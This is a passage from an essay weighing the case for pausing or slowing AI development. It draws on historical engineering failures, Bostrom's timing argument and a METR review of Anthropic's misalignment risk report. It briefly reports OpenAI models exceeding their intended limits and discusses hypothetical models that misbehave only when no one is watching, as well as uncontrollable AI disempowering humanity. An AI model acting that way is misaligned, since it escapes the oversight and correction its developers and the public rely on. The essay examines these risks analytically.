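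A limit that covered every serious competitor would make caution much less of a disadvantage, because nobody would fall behind by obeying it. But nobody has yet shown that the competitors would agree to one, and the Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement from several well-funded laboratories in more than one country.

### Harm that nobody can repair

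The Liberty ships come closest to meeting the fourth premise. Most of the cracked ships survived, and yards could fit steel straps to stop further cracks. Nothing could undo the radiation dose that villagers downstream of Mayak had received. AI can cause both repairable and irreversible harm. A company can withdraw a faulty product within hours, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied. Gibbons cites two experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of such a widely usable capability.

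The worst case is an AI that its makers can't control and that kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Comparing delays makes sense only if work can resume after an accident. The break-even accident probability falls towards zero as the delay an accident would cause becomes permanent. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that even Nazi slavery was better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The physicists could calculate that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence.

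Supporters of speed have a good reply, which is that waiting also does permanent harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe was above

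1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a safety programme usually requires only a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could save all of them, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For a two-week pause, the figure is about 0.03 points. Anyone who also values future generations should accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk.

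Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His argument is strong against delays that achieve nothing, but it gives little support to skipping a test that would make a catastrophe noticeably less likely.

### Would the problems show in time?

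When a pipe burst on USS Nautilus at the dock, the Navy treated it as a warning about every pipe in the engine room. NASA saw damaged seals on one shuttle flight after another and kept launching. The biologists who tested DDT in the 1940s had no reason to look at eggshells. So the fifth premise holds only if the fault is visible and someone is looking for it, recognises it as a warning and has the power to stop the work.

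OpenAI's incidents are fairly good evidence for the premise. Staff noticed that models had exceeded their intended limits, and the company stopped work before anyone reported a disaster. A supporter of moving fast could argue that this is how learning by doing should work, and that researchers would never have found these weaknesses in less capable models. But both incidents left visible traces, so they provide much less evidence about a model that misbehaves only when no one is watching.

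An October 2026 review by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, shows how hard it is to tell whether such a problem exists. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

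METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence of whether the safeguards work. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that they do. If the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, none will happen whether or not the safeguards work, so a year without one should leave the reviewer's confidence at 50%. Treating that year as proof of good safety work would be outcome bias.

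For the models that METR reviewed, Anthropic could rightly answer that low risk is what matters to the public, whatever the reason for it. But companies are trying to make the next models more capable, and each success weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Keeping the risk low then depends more on the safeguards, and METR had not seen enough evidence that they could do that.
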